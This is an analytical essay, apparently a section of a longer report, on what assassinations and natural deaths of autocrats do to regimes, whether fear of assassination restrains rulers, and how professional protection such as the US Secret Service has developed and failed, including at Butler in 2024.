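A fatal heart attack also removes a ruler suddenly, but without a killer whose motives or allies might shape what follows. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) concluded in *When Dictators Die* that natural deaths in office seldom lead to a new regime. Their figures, published in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, compare all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012 with autocrats who left in other ways, such as through coups, revolts and term limits.

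| | Natural death in office | Other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Regimes that fell within a year and became democracies | 30% | 46% |

The last row counts only the regimes that fell. Of the 79 natural deaths, about ten brought down the regime within a year, and about three of those led to democracy, which is roughly 4% of the total. The equivalent share for other exits is about 26%. Much of that difference arises because the other exits include revolts, which are already attacks on the regime, rather than from any effect of death itself.

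Good Authority explains the calm by the interests of the people left behind. A dictator who dies after sixteen years in office is surrounded by people who chose to support him, and they will keep their privileges only if they agree on a replacement quickly. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution made the chairman of the senate his temporary successor. The elite chose the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, instead, and the system continued without interruption. Regimes without a strong party or army to manage the handover were more fragile, but even among highly personalised regimes, 78% survived the leader's death.

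These results are compatible with the effect of assassinations. Adding 13 percentage points to a background chance of 4% gives about 17%, so about five in six autocracies would remain autocracies the year after a successful assassination. That is also the usual outcome after a natural death, but exceptions are more common after an assassination. This might be because an assassination gives the elite no warning, while an old ruler's illness can give his colleagues months to prepare. Assassins also kill some rulers before they have had time to surround themselves with dependable supporters.

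A long reign seems to make democracy less likely afterwards, however the reign ends. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, between 1992 and 2019. A year after the departure of a leader who had ruled for twenty years or more, the same regime was still in place in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and a democracy had in 24%. Democracy followed 48% of leaders who had governed for less than twenty years. Long-serving rulers tend to weaken the courts, parties and civic groups that a democracy would need, and their deaths do not restore these institutions.

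A ruler's departure may still do some good. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tended to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader left, especially if the leader had ruled for at least twenty years. Khrushchev's relaxation after Stalin is the familiar example. Part of the easing may be a return to the country's normal level of repression, since repression also tends to rise towards the end of a long reign. That return still matters a great deal to the country's prisoners, but counts of transitions to democracy don't measure it.

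### Iran after February 2026

An American and Israeli attack killed Ali Khamenei, who had been Iran's supreme leader since 1989. Under Iran's constitution, an elected assembly of clerics chooses the next leader, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba soon held the office. The Islamic Republic had survived assassinations before. In 1981, when it was two years old, a bomb killed both its president and its prime minister, and the Combating Terrorism Center counts 34 members of parliament assassinated that year.

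After Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father as Iran's leader, it was still unclear who held power. He had never had a government post, although observers believed he was second-in-command in his father's office, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP report from June 2026. By then he had issued a dozen written messages in his father's confrontational style but had not appeared in public. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (1 July 2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions, and that it was unclear how much authority he had. Goat (2026), in *Who is in charge of Iran?*, described factions trying to exploit the vacuum left by his absence.

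Later accounts suggest that the circle of power narrowed. *Iran's next opposition will come from inside its shrinking regime* (Al Nuaimi, 2026) argued in August that the Revolutionary Guards, the military force created to protect the Islamic Republic, were redefining who belonged to the inner circle. By December, *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) judged that Mojtaba Khamenei was consolidating his position, and saw the rise of Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, as a gain for hardliners closer to him. Neither article describes a move towards democracy. Both are opinion articles about a secretive government, and they may be wrong about who is winning.

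So far, the formal institutions have survived the death of the man who led them for 36 years, but influence within them has shifted. Devereaux's argument about offices would predict this outcome, which is also the most common one when a long-serving autocrat leaves.

Iran's failure to become a democracy since February 2026 is almost no evidence against the finding that assassinations of autocrats promote democracy on average. A country will fail to democratise 83% of the time if the finding is correct and the chance of a transition is 17%, and 96% of the time if assassinations have no effect and the chance stays at 4%. Somebody who thought these two possibilities equally likely before February 2026 should now lower the probability that the effect is real from 50% to about 46%.

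Iran also has no comparison case in which the strike missed. The attack that killed Khamenei opened a war that killed other senior figures too. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that President Trump said it had removed a "first set" and a "second set" of leaders. Had the whole regime fallen, nobody could have separated the effect of Khamenei's death from that of the bombing or the loss of so many of his colleagues. The war may equally have helped the regime survive, by making the Guards harder to do without and by letting them treat opponents as allies of the enemy. If an Iranian acting alone had killed Khamenei in peacetime, the contest for power might have been very different.

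## Whether fear of assassination restrains tyrants

Fear of assassination could affect every decision a ruler makes, while an actual assassination can change a country only once in a reign. If that fear makes rulers even slightly gentler, it may do more good than all the moves to democracy that have followed actual killings, but it could also make rulers harsher.

### When fear deters an abuse

Suppose that a ruler is thinking of seizing a rival's fortune or jailing a popular critic. Fear of assassination will stop him only if

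added risk of death × what he would lose by dying > what he would gain from the abuse

and only if he has no cheaper way of dealing with the danger.

The invented ruler from earlier has a 0.6% chance of being assassinated each year. In this example, the abuse would double that to 1.2% for one year. He expects another twenty years in power and thinks of death as losing all of them, so the added risk is an expected loss of 0.6% of twenty years, or about 44 days of rule. He will commit the abuse only if it is worth more to him than those 44 days.

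Now suppose he could hire extra guards, at an expense he considers equal to losing ten days of rule, and they would remove two-thirds of the added risk. The remaining third is equivalent to losing about fifteen days. The total loss is twenty-five days, less than the month he would gain, so he goes ahead. Arresting the people most likely to attack him might work just as well, and it would add new victims to the original one.

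Fear of assassination deters a ruler from an abuse only if the abuse makes his assassination more likely. A ruler whom thousands of people already want dead adds little to his danger by wronging one more, and an old or sick ruler has fewer years to lose. Some abuses make a ruler safer, such as killing a general who really is plotting against him, and in those cases fear gives him a reason to commit the abuse.

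### The case for restraint

War and economic sanctions hurt a tyrant's subjects more than they hurt him, but an assassin threatens the tyrant himself. If behaving better would reduce the threat, he has a strong personal reason to do so.

Xenophon's *Hiero*, written in the fourth century BC, contains an early version of this argument. The dialogue imagines the poet Simonides visiting Hiero, who ruled Syracuse in the 470s BC. Simonides advises him to spend his wealth on the city and to have his hired soldiers protect all the citizens, who will then want to keep him alive. On this view, popularity is the cheapest protection, and a ruler gets it by governing well. Simonides also gives the less high-minded advice that Hiero should hand out prizes himself and leave punishments to others, which would shift blame away from him while people were still punished.

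Uncertainty can also make a ruler careful. *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2016) models a dictator who enriches himself at his people's expense and does not know how much they will tolerate before they revolt. He takes only a little more each year because he may be close to that limit. The model is about revolution, but a ruler is just as unsure which grievance will produce an assassin. This caution tends to wear off, because each unpunished abuse makes the ruler more confident about the next.

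Tsar Alexander II of Russia made concessions after repeated attempts on his life. In February 1880 revolutionaries set off a bomb beneath a dining room in the Winter Palace. Alexander then gave sweeping powers to General Mikhail Loris-Melikov, who hunted the revolutionaries but also eased censorship and proposed that elected representatives help draft laws. Alexander approved the proposal one morning in March 1881. The revolutionaries killed him later that day, and his son abandoned the plan. The attacks probably helped win the concessions, although Alexander had carried out large reforms long before anyone tried to kill him. But the concessions did not make him safer, because his attackers wanted to end the autocracy altogether.

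### How fear can make a ruler worse

For most of Xenophon's dialogue, Hiero complains that a tyrant's life is miserable. In E. C. Marchant's translation, he describes what it is like "to fear a crowd, and yet fear solitude", and to fear both going unguarded and the guards themselves.

Hiero says that tyrants recognise good men as well as anybody, and fear them. Brave men might risk something for freedom, clever men might devise a plot, and the people might prefer to follow a just man. A tyrant who has killed such men has to rely on the dishonest, the self-indulgent and the servile. He also prefers his subjects poor, because poverty makes them submissive, and he robs temples and citizens to pay his guards. He commits each of these abuses to protect himself, but when the men he feared are dead he feels no safer and is more watchful than before.

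*Hiero* is fiction, and the real Hiero died of an illness while still in power. But several modern rulers have responded to failed attacks in much the way the character describes. On a single day in August 1918, one attacker shot and wounded Lenin and another killed the head of the Petrograd secret police. The Bolsheviks proclaimed a "Red Terror" and executed thousands of people. After a bomb failed to kill Hitler in July 1944, the Gestapo arrested thousands, including relatives of the plotters. In July 1982 gunmen fired on Saddam Hussein's convoy in the Iraqi town of Dujail. His security forces rounded up hundreds of inhabitants, and a court later sentenced 148 men and boys to death.

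All three regimes were already killing their opponents, and Russia was in a civil war, so it is hard to know how much of the violence the attacks caused. The connection is clearest in Dujail, because the regime singled out the town where the attack happened. These cases are also famous because the reprisals were terrible, whereas few people remember rulers who survived an attack and did not retaliate. On average, a failed attempt may slightly reduce a country's chance of becoming a democracy, but that estimate is uncertain and does not measure repression directly.

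A ruler may also have reason to think that mercy is dangerous. *Tenure through Tyranny?* (Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood, 2022) tracked leaders in 69 African and Latin American states monthly from 1990 to 2006. Coups were more likely when a government responded to dissent less harshly than is normal for such a challenge, and revolutions were more likely when it responded far more harshly. Insiders remove many more dictators than crowds do, so a dictator who cares only about survival may decide that it is safer to be too harsh than too lenient. The study concerns removal from office rather than assassination, but the officers who might stage a coup are often the people best placed to kill him.

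### Not knowing who is loyal

Fear can improve a ruler's conduct only if he can tell which conduct makes him safer. The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) thought that dictators are badly placed to find out, because they cannot know whether people admire them or are just obeying them. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, he gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent Nero every prize for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

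Wintrobe argued that frightened subjects hide their opinions, so a dictator who becomes more powerful knows less about his enemies and has more reason to be afraid. This ignorance weakens his incentive to behave well. If subjects applaud a mild decree as loudly as a cruel one, he cannot tell whether mildness has made anyone less likely to kill him.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) modelled this argument mathematically in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* and reached a different conclusion about safety. In the model, people always cheer a popular ruler. They sometimes cheer an unpopular one too, more often when the regime is more repressive. The ruler hears the cheers and decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising always keeps him in power, and it is easier if the regime is already repressive.

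Suppose that a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular. If people would cheer an unpopular ruler half the time, then the probability that he is popular, given that he hears cheering, is

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 57%

If repression makes people cheer an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, the probability that a ruler they cheer is popular is only 43%, so he learns almost nothing from applause that used to reassure him a little.

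In the most repressive regimes, the ruler ignores the cheering and mobilises every time, even when nobody is planning to challenge him. In moderately repressive regimes, he may gamble that the cheers are sincere. Ceaușescu made this gamble in December 1989, when he addressed a crowd his officials had assembled in Bucharest and was visibly shocked to hear it jeer. In the mildest regimes, applause is believable enough that opponents do not challenge the ruler, and he does not need to mobilise.

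So repression can keep a ruler safe even while it keeps him ignorant, and Wintrobe's conclusion that he must become less secure does not always follow. A threatened ruler may therefore find it easier to increase repression than to show restraint. But the model assumes that mobilising the security forces defeats every challenge, and mobilising them would be less effective against an assassin who belonged to them.

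### Fear of what happens after leaving office

Hiero says that a tyrant who fears being killed can't resign, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed, jailed or killed. Modern figures suggest that many rulers have good reason to worry about what will happen to them after they leave office. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that 80% of leaders who lost office irregularly, for instance in a coup, suffered exile, prison or death, compared with only about 8% of those who left by regular means, such as an election.

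*How Tyrants Fall* (2024), an article in the newsletter The Garden of Forking Paths about political scientist Marcel Dirsus's book of the same name, reports that two-thirds of personalist dictators who lose power end up in prison, in exile or dead. Choosing a friendly successor does not remove this danger, because anyone strong enough to protect a former dictator is also strong enough to destroy him. His supporters may also want him to stay in power, since they could lose their wealth and face trial for crimes they committed on his behalf.

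In the model by Larcom and colleagues, the dictator is cautious early on, but this fear eventually makes him more repressive. Once an opposition has formed, his expected punishment is the chance that it overthrows him multiplied by how severely it would then punish him. The severity depends on his past abuses, and he can reduce the chance by repressing people now. Suppose that repression would cut the chance of overthrow from 20% to 10% but lose him 5 units of whatever he values. If his punishment would be 10 units, repression lowers his expected punishment by only 1 unit, so he refrains. If it would be 100, repression lowers it by 10, so he goes ahead. That adds to his past abuses, which gives him even more reason to repress people the following year.

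Two rulers with the same character can therefore behave very differently. A ruler who meets serious opposition early has little to answer for, so he can ease off safely. If the opposition appears only after years of abuse, he no longer can. Larcom and colleagues compare Jerry Rawlings of Ghana with Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe. Rawlings began with killings and torture after he seized power in 1981, but soon faced unrest at home and pressure from abroad. He later allowed elections and gave up power when his two terms ended.

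Mugabe began with a reputation for reconciliation, but his forces massacred supporters of a rival during the 1980s and nobody punished him. His former spokesman Jonathan Moyo thought the killings were part of the reason Mugabe wanted to stay in office until he died. The army removed him in 2017, and he died in a Singapore hospital two years later without standing trial. The comparison illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because Ghana and Zimbabwe differed in many other ways.

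The same fear can affect whom a ruler trusts and whether he goes to war. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, another theoretical paper, argues that repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose later. He then cares more about his advisers' loyalty and less about their competence, and makes worse decisions. Goemans argues that leaders who fear violent removal have a special reason to start a war, because it lets them send dangerous officers to the front.

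His example is Idi Amin of Uganda, who began purging his inner circle in 1978 as his control weakened. Soldiers loyal to one of the victims mutinied. Amin's forces crushed the mutiny and chased the survivors into Tanzania, which started a war that drove him from office. In later work with the political scientist Alexandre Debs, Goemans found that leaders are less willing to make concessions for peace when losing office would be dangerous for them.

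Rulers who lose office violently may have governed worse, so the gap between 8% and 80% may not come only from how they left. The gap still gives rulers a reason to hold on to power. Punishing tyrants therefore involves a trade-off. The rewards that Athens offered for killing tyrants might have deterred people from seizing power, but they also gave a tyrant already in power a reason never to step down. An amnesty would make leaving easier, but it would also make seizing power less risky.

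Saddam's case shows that a ruler's measures against assassins can themselves endanger him. After the American invasion, an Iraqi court convicted him of the killings that followed the Dujail attack, and the government hanged him in December 2006.

### Which leaders people attack

Fear of assassination can restrain tyrants only if they are in more danger than other leaders. Jones and Olken found that attempts were about 30% more likely against autocrats than against democratic leaders. Attempts were also more than twice as likely in wartime, and more common in populous countries, which have more potential attackers but still only one leader.

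A 30% difference is so small that hardly any ruler would give up absolute power to avoid it. If a democratic leader had a 2% chance of facing an attempt each year, an autocrat's chance would be 2.6%. One in four serious attempts kills the leader, so the autocrat's extra risk of death would be about 0.15 percentage points a year. For a ruler expecting twenty more years in power, each year of that extra risk is equivalent to losing about eleven days of rule.

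This calculation understates the autocrat's danger because it leaves out coups. It also takes his protection as given. Far more people may want to kill him, with guards, informers and prisons stopping most of them before they can try. If so, he has already found it easier to protect himself than to govern well.

*Sic semper tyrannis?* (2006), by Iqbal and Zorn, covers killings of heads of state between 1946 and 2000. It found that repressive leaders were more likely to be assassinated, but the effect of repression depended on how much power they had. Weak, repressive leaders outside democracies faced the highest risk.

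The result suggests that strong tyrants can partly protect themselves from the anger they cause. A ruler who controls the army, the police and the courts can break up plots and make potential conspirators too frightened to trust one another. If so, the threat of assassination is greatest for rulers with limited power and smallest for those who can do the most harm. Alternatively, a weak ruler may become repressive because his rivals are already close to killing him, in which case his repression would be a result of the danger as well as a cause.

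The Combating Terrorism Center's conclusion is hard to reconcile with this one. In its data for 1946 to 2013, heads of state were most at risk in authoritarian countries with powerful leaders and no clear rules of succession. The Center reasoned that killing such a leader offers the best prospect of changing the country. Both explanations could be partly right, since power makes a ruler both a more valuable target and harder to reach. The two studies also define assassination and power differently, so the idea that power protects a tyrant is plausible but unsettled.

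### Elected politicians

A tyrant can avoid much of the exposure that democratic leaders face. Democratic leaders have to ask for votes, which means appearing at announced times among people they don't know. A gunman shot Robert Fico in May 2024 while he was greeting members of the public, and another wounded Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Pennsylvania that July. In Colombia, the senator and presidential hopeful Miguel Uribe Turbay died two months after a gunman shot him at a campaign event in June 2025.

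The Combating Terrorism Center found that attackers almost never targeted ordinary legislators in democracies, although election periods raised the risk of assassination in general. Since its data ended, attackers have murdered two British members of parliament, Jo Cox in 2016 and David Amess in 2021. In June 2025 a man disguised as a police officer killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House of Representatives, and her husband at their home.

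Threats are much more common than attacks. The United States Capitol Police investigated 9,474 threats and other worrying communications or behaviour directed at members of Congress, their families and their staff in 2024, and 14,938 in 2025. The totals include many messages from people who would never attack anyone, and some of the increase may come from better reporting.

Some evidence suggests that threats and abuse drive people out of politics. In a Brennan Center for Justice survey published in January 2024, about four in ten American local officeholders said abuse had made them less willing to run again or seek higher office. Not everyone who says this will leave, but some politicians do. The British MP Mike Freer announced in early 2024 that he would not stand again, after a series of threats and an arson attack on his office.

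Fear of assassination clearly affects how elected politicians behave, but it does little to discourage abuse of power. The people most likely to quit are those who mind the danger most or have families to protect, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Voters can already remove a bad representative, so they gain nothing from a threat that also drives out good ones. Leaving office may be the most dangerous choice for a tyrant, but it usually lets an elected politician escape much of the danger.

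### What evidence of restraint would look like

A purge leaves graves, prisoners and court records, but an abuse that a ruler considered and then abandoned may leave no evidence. A year without arrests might mean that the ruler was afraid to order them, that he never wanted to, or that earlier arrests had already silenced everyone.

Counting a ruler's total abuses can also hide the effect of fear. Suppose a ruler would have committed a hundred abuses if he had felt safe. Fear stops him from committing ten of them but leads him to commit ten others against people he suspects. Historians would still count a hundred and might conclude that fear had made no difference.

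A good test would need something that changed a ruler's sense of danger without otherwise changing his politics. One candidate is an attack by a deluded stranger with no connection to the opposition. Researchers could compare arrests, killings and censorship in the months before and after the attack with those in similar countries where there was no attack. They would need to separate abuses that protect the ruler from those that enrich or please him, because fear might increase the first kind and reduce the second. The assassination of a neighbouring ruler might offer a similar test, as long as it did not also inspire rebels at home.

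Private records would help to explain the results. In 2003, American forces captured recordings of many of Saddam's meetings, and archives of this kind might show a ruler dropping a plan because somebody could kill him for it. But he might have given his colleagues a more flattering reason, or rejected the idea before mentioning it to anyone.

There is better evidence that fear of assassination can make rulers worse than that it makes them better, partly because reprisals are much easier to see than restraint. But the risk of assassination differs little between autocrats and democratic leaders, and a strong ruler can easily buy protection, so this fear is unlikely to do much to restrain a secure tyrant. It could matter more to a ruler who is still weak, has committed few crimes and could leave office safely.

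## Bodyguards and professional protection

Kings have always had armed guards, but protection as a profession, with training, planning and specialised staff, developed mostly in the twentieth century. The United States is the best-documented case, because Congress and outside panels have repeatedly investigated the Secret Service's failures and published what they found.

### From Lincoln to Reagan

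Abraham Lincoln had no permanent professional guard. From late 1864, a few Washington policemen took turns accompanying him, and the one on duty at Ford's Theatre in April 1865 had left his post when John Wilkes Booth entered the president's box. James Garfield had no guard when a man shot him in a railway station in 1881.

The Treasury founded the Secret Service in 1865 to catch counterfeiters, and its agents began guarding presidents part-time in 1894. Some of them were nearby when an anarchist shot William McKinley at a public reception in September 1901. *How the Secret Service was able to stop the WHCA dinner shooting* (Mihalek, 2026) dates the agency's protective mission to McKinley's assassination. By 1902 two agents were working full-time at the White House.

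After Lee Harvey Oswald killed John F. Kennedy in 1963, the Warren Commission criticised the Secret Service's preparations in Dallas and its poor exchange of information with the FBI, which knew Oswald was in the city. The Service hired many more agents, and presidents stopped riding in open cars. Congress extended protection to former presidents in 1965 and to major presidential candidates in 1968, after Robert Kennedy was murdered.

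The next big changes followed the shooting of Ronald Reagan outside the Washington Hilton in March 1981. Metal detectors became routine for crowds near the president. The hotel added a special entrance and a private holding room for presidents, according to Michigan Public's *Here's a look inside security at the White House Correspondents' Association Dinner* (2026).

Assassins killed three U.S. presidents in the 112 years before full-time protection and one in the 125 years since. Four deaths are too few to be strong evidence that the danger fell. If it had stayed the same, there would still be about a 27% chance of at least three of the four deaths falling in the earlier period.

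### Russia's Federal Protective Service

The US Secret Service has about 8,000 employees, and many of them investigate financial crime. Russia's Federal Protective Service, which descends from the KGB directorate that guarded Soviet leaders, is much larger. Outside estimates put its staff in the tens of thousands. It also runs the government's secure communications, commands the Kremlin's ceremonial regiment, conducts surveillance and carries out private opinion polls for the leadership. A service with these powers can look for disloyal officials as well as outside attackers.

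Russia's Federal Protective Service answers directly to the president. Vladimir Putin has promoted men from his own guard to powerful posts. Viktor Zolotov, who ran his personal security for over a decade, now commands the National Guard. Such careers give bodyguards a strong reason to keep their ruler alive, but they also put men who know his habits in charge of troops. Neither the Russian parliament nor any auditor publishes reviews of the service's mistakes, so outsiders can't tell whether it protects a leader better than the US Secret Service or is only better at hiding its failures.

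### How protection works

Most of the work of protecting a leader happens before he arrives. An advance team visits the site, divides responsibilities with local police, and plans how to reach a hospital. On the day, officers screen people for weapons and keep anyone they haven't screened at a distance. In an attack, the agents closest to the leader mainly shield him and move him away, and they leave most of the fighting to others.

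The shooting of Reagan shows why bodyguards' actions after the first shot matter. One agent pushed the president into his car while another stepped into the line of fire and took a bullet. On the way to the White House, the first agent saw blood on Reagan's lips and sent the car to a hospital instead. Reagan lost about half his blood but survived.

Protectors arrange these measures in layers, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. Suppose that there are three layers and each stops 80% of the attackers who reach it. If they fail independently, the share of attackers who get through all three is

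0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

But one mistake can weaken every layer at once. Suppose that on one occasion in twenty the radios fail or nobody knows who is in charge, and each layer then stops only 40%. On those days 21.6% of attackers get through, and the average over all days is

(0.95 × 0.8%) + (0.05 × 21.6%) = 1.84%

The overall risk has more than doubled, and well over half of it comes from the bad days. A fourth layer that depended on the same radios would help less than its designers expect.

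### The constant success rate

Jones and Olken found that about a quarter of serious attempts on national leaders succeeded, with no clear trend since 1875. A sceptic might conclude that a century of armoured cars and trained agents has not made leaders any safer.

The share of attacks that succeed does not show how many leaders protection saves, because guards also prevent attacks. Suppose that 80 people would attack leaders who had no guards, and 20 of them would kill. Suppose also that guards would prevent half of these attacks, by deterring attackers or catching them on the way, and would be equally likely to stop competent and incompetent attackers. With guards, there would be 40 attacks and ten deaths. The success rate would still be 25%, but half as many leaders would die. For the invented ruler with a 2.4% yearly chance of being attacked, the same change would cut the risk of assassination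 over twenty years from 11% to about 6%.

Protection can raise the success rate of assassination attempts. If guards prevent 40 of the 60 attacks that would have failed but only 8 of the 20 that would have killed a leader, 32 attacks remain and 12 leaders die. The success rate rises from 25% to 37.5%, although the guards saved eight leaders.

In September 2024, a Secret Service agent checking a Florida golf course ahead of Donald Trump, then a former president, found a gunman lying in wait. The agent opened fire, the man fled, and police arrested him, according to the House Task Force's *Final Report of Findings and Recommendations* (2024). The gunman had not fired, so even if Trump had been a sitting president, the case would not have entered the count of serious attempts, which leaves out much of the best protective work.

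Measures that take effect once an attack has begun, such as body armour, evacuation and surgery, should turn deaths into failed attempts and so lower the success rate of attacks. That rate has stayed constant, so either these measures have saved few leaders or something else has offset them, such as deadlier weapons or guards who screen out the clumsiest attackers.

A leader's yearly risk of assassination fell from nearly 1% in the 1910s to below 0.3% by the early 2000s. If about a quarter of attacks killed the leader throughout this period, the yearly chance of a serious attempt must have fallen from nearly 4% to about 1.2%. Almost all of the decline in risk therefore came from fewer attacks per leader, either because protectors prevented more of them or because fewer people wanted to try.

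With a consistent record of foiled plots, researchers could tell whether attacks have declined because protection and policing have improved or because fewer people are plotting. If attacks fell from 80 to 40 between two periods while the number of plots stayed at 100, protectors and police became better at stopping them. If plots also fell, from 100 to 50, the share that got through was 80% in both periods, and attacks halved because fewer people were plotting. The record would need to cover many countries over a long time and include how far each plot got and who stopped it.

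Nobody has a reliable record of foiled assassination plots. Protective services keep cases secret, police may exaggerate what they prevented, and dictators invent plots to justify arrests. Many real incidents are also hard to classify. *2 arrested near White House in separate vehicle crash, barricade incidents* (Kosmas and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that police arrested two people outside the White House on 9 November 2026, one after a vehicle crash and the other after a separate incident at a barrier. A researcher would have to decide whether either incident was a plot against the president.

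Researchers could also compare leaders whose protection changed for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a budget cut or a fixed date when candidates become eligible for it. But attacks are so rare that this would take decades to produce an answer.

### Other reasons leaders may be safer

Anarchists killed several heads of state around 1900, but their movement had faded long before protective services reached their present size. Elections also gave more people a way to remove leaders without killing them.

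Part of the fall may come from the addition of new countries to the average. Populous countries see more attempts, and many of the states founded after 1945 are small. If the leaders of fifty countries each faced a 1% yearly risk, and 140 small states whose leaders faced a 0.1% risk were then added, the average would fall to about 0.34% without any leader becoming safer. These numbers are invented, but the resulting fall is close to the real one. A fair test of protection would follow the same countries over time.

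Medicine has certainly saved some leaders, including the Slovak prime minister Robert Fico in 2024. Surgeons today would probably have saved Garfield, whose doctors probed his wound with unwashed fingers after he was shot in 1881, and who died eleven weeks later, largely of infection. They might well have saved McKinley, who died of gangrene eight days after he was shot. The sociologist Anthony Harris and colleagues argued in 2002 that better emergency care had made criminal assaults in the United States much less deadly since 1960. But most of the improvement in leaders' safety comes from a fall in attacks per leader, which medicine can't explain.

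### Attacks on less protected people

If a president is too hard to reach, an attacker may choose an easier target. In 1972 Arthur Bremer followed Richard Nixon to Canada, found no opportunity to shoot him, and a month later shot and paralysed George Wallace, who was running for president. Wallace also had Secret Service agents, but he was shaking hands in a crowd when Bremer shot him.

The historian Simon Ball's book *Death to Order* covers many less famous victims of assassination. According to Ware's (2026) summary of the book in *Assassination and the Making of the Modern World*, mid-level officials were often the most vulnerable, including colonial administrators who worked with little protection. Ball calls state protection "the core signifier of the elite". In the United States, gunmen killed the state legislator Melissa Hortman and the political commentator Charlie Kirk in 2025, and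 neither had protection like a president's.

These killings are consistent with displacement but don't prove it. There are thousands of legislators and officials for every president, so they would make up many of the victims even if no attacker ever changed targets. To show displacement, researchers would need to know that the attacker had first wanted to kill someone better protected, as Bremer had.

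The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that terrorists switched methods after airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. An organisation that wants publicity or concessions can get them in several ways, whereas a man obsessed with one leader may have no substitute target. Organised groups are therefore probably more likely than lone attackers to switch.

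Protection saves fewer lives if even some attackers turn to other targets. Suppose guards prevent ten attacks on a president, each with a 25% chance of killing the president, but three of the attackers attack officials instead, each with a 50% chance of killing the target. The guards prevent 2.5 expected deaths and displacement causes 1.5, so the net reduction is one expected death. Some of the danger has also moved from the president to the officials who carry out the president's orders.

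### What the Butler reviews found

On 13 July 2024 a 20-year-old man fired eight shots at Trump during a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. He wounded Trump, killed a spectator named Corey Comperatore, and seriously injured two others. At least five official reviews followed, and they agree that the Secret Service could have prevented the attack.

The House Task Force found no single decision that explained the security failure when Donald Trump was shot in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024. Agents with little planning experience had major responsibilities at a difficult site, and some did not clearly understand their roles. The Secret Service had recognised an area beside the venue as high-risk, but its agents and the local police each believed the other was watching it. Some equipment did not work for hours.

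Poor communication made every other failure worse. The U.S. Secret Service (2024) admitted in its inquiry that it had planned to seat local agencies in one room, but only one sent anybody. The others worked from a separate command post. Police noticed the gunman behaving suspiciously before he fired, but they told only a few people by phone instead of broadcasting it. Trump's guards, who could have kept him off the stage, did not know.

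The reviews differ over how far up the chain of command the blame should go. *Gaps in Policy and Threat Information Sharing Hindered Efforts* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, stressed written policy and the handling of intelligence. Senior officials had known of a threat to Trump, unrelated to the Butler gunman, but had not told the rally's planners. The Warren Commission had made a similar complaint sixty years earlier.

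In a report by its chairman, Rand Paul, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) put more blame on headquarters, which had denied or left unanswered at least ten requests for extra staff and equipment during the campaign. Some agents had stopped asking. The Service suspended six people without pay for 10 to 42 days and fired nobody. A panel appointed by the Department of Homeland Security blamed the agency's culture of "doing more with less". It warned that "another Butler can and will happen again" without fundamental reform, according to WHYY's *Panel looking into Trump assassination attempt says Secret Service needs ‘fundamental reform’*.

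Investigators search hardest for mistakes after a disaster, so reviews of this kind seldom establish how many uneventful rallies had the same ones. According to GAO, the Secret Service secured about 6,100 visits in 2024. If planners had done as badly on one visit in a hundred, that would be about sixty visits a year, nearly all of which would have passed without an attack. Agents could easily have concluded that their methods worked, because a protective service may go years without anyone testing its work.

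### Reforms and later attacks

By November 2024 the Service had assigned more agents to Trump, arranged to borrow personnel from other agencies, expanded its use of drones and counter-drone defences, and required its staff to share command posts with local police. A year after the attack, GAO found that many of the revised policies still lacked necessary detail. It made eight recommendations, which the Department of Homeland Security accepted. Carter (2026) reported in *New threats test post-Butler Secret Service reforms* that the Service had overhauled its intelligence work and communications.

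On 25 April 2026 a gunman ran past a checkpoint at the Washington Hilton, where Trump was attending the White House Correspondents' Association dinner. Officers stopped him outside the ballroom. One officer's bullet-resistant vest stopped a bullet, according to WHYY's *A gunman tried to breach Trump at the White House Correspondents’ Association*. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the response "a massive security success story", according to Axios' *Blanche praises shooting response as former agents warn of America's spiraling violence* (2026). Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Is Secret Service to blame for White House dinner shooting chaos?* (2026) asked how the gunman had got past the checkpoint.

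Both reactions are reasonable, because one layer of security failed but the next one held, whereas in Butler the failure spread. But one evening is too little evidence to credit the reforms. If a quarter of serious attempts kill, there is a 56% chance that two in a row will fail even if protection has not improved. The agent at the Florida golf course also found his gunman only two months after Butler, before most of the reforms could have taken effect.

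The Service's workload has meanwhile grown. In July 2026 officials said that threats since January were nearly 40% higher than in the same period of 2025, according to CBS News' *Secret Service warns of sharp rise in threat levels*. In November, Political Wire's *Secret Service Faces Fresh Pressures* (2026), citing the Washington Sun, described the agency as rushing to hire staff for the 2028 campaign after a senior official left. Both parties may have many candidates that year, and inexperienced planners were among the causes of the failure in Butler.

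## Identifying attackers before they act

A bodyguard may have only a second or two to stop an attack, but many attackers prepare for days or months, and some tell others what they are thinking. Threat assessment tries to find and stop them during that time. When it leads to treatment or other help, it may also reduce the share of potential attackers who attempt an attack.

### From profiles to behaviour

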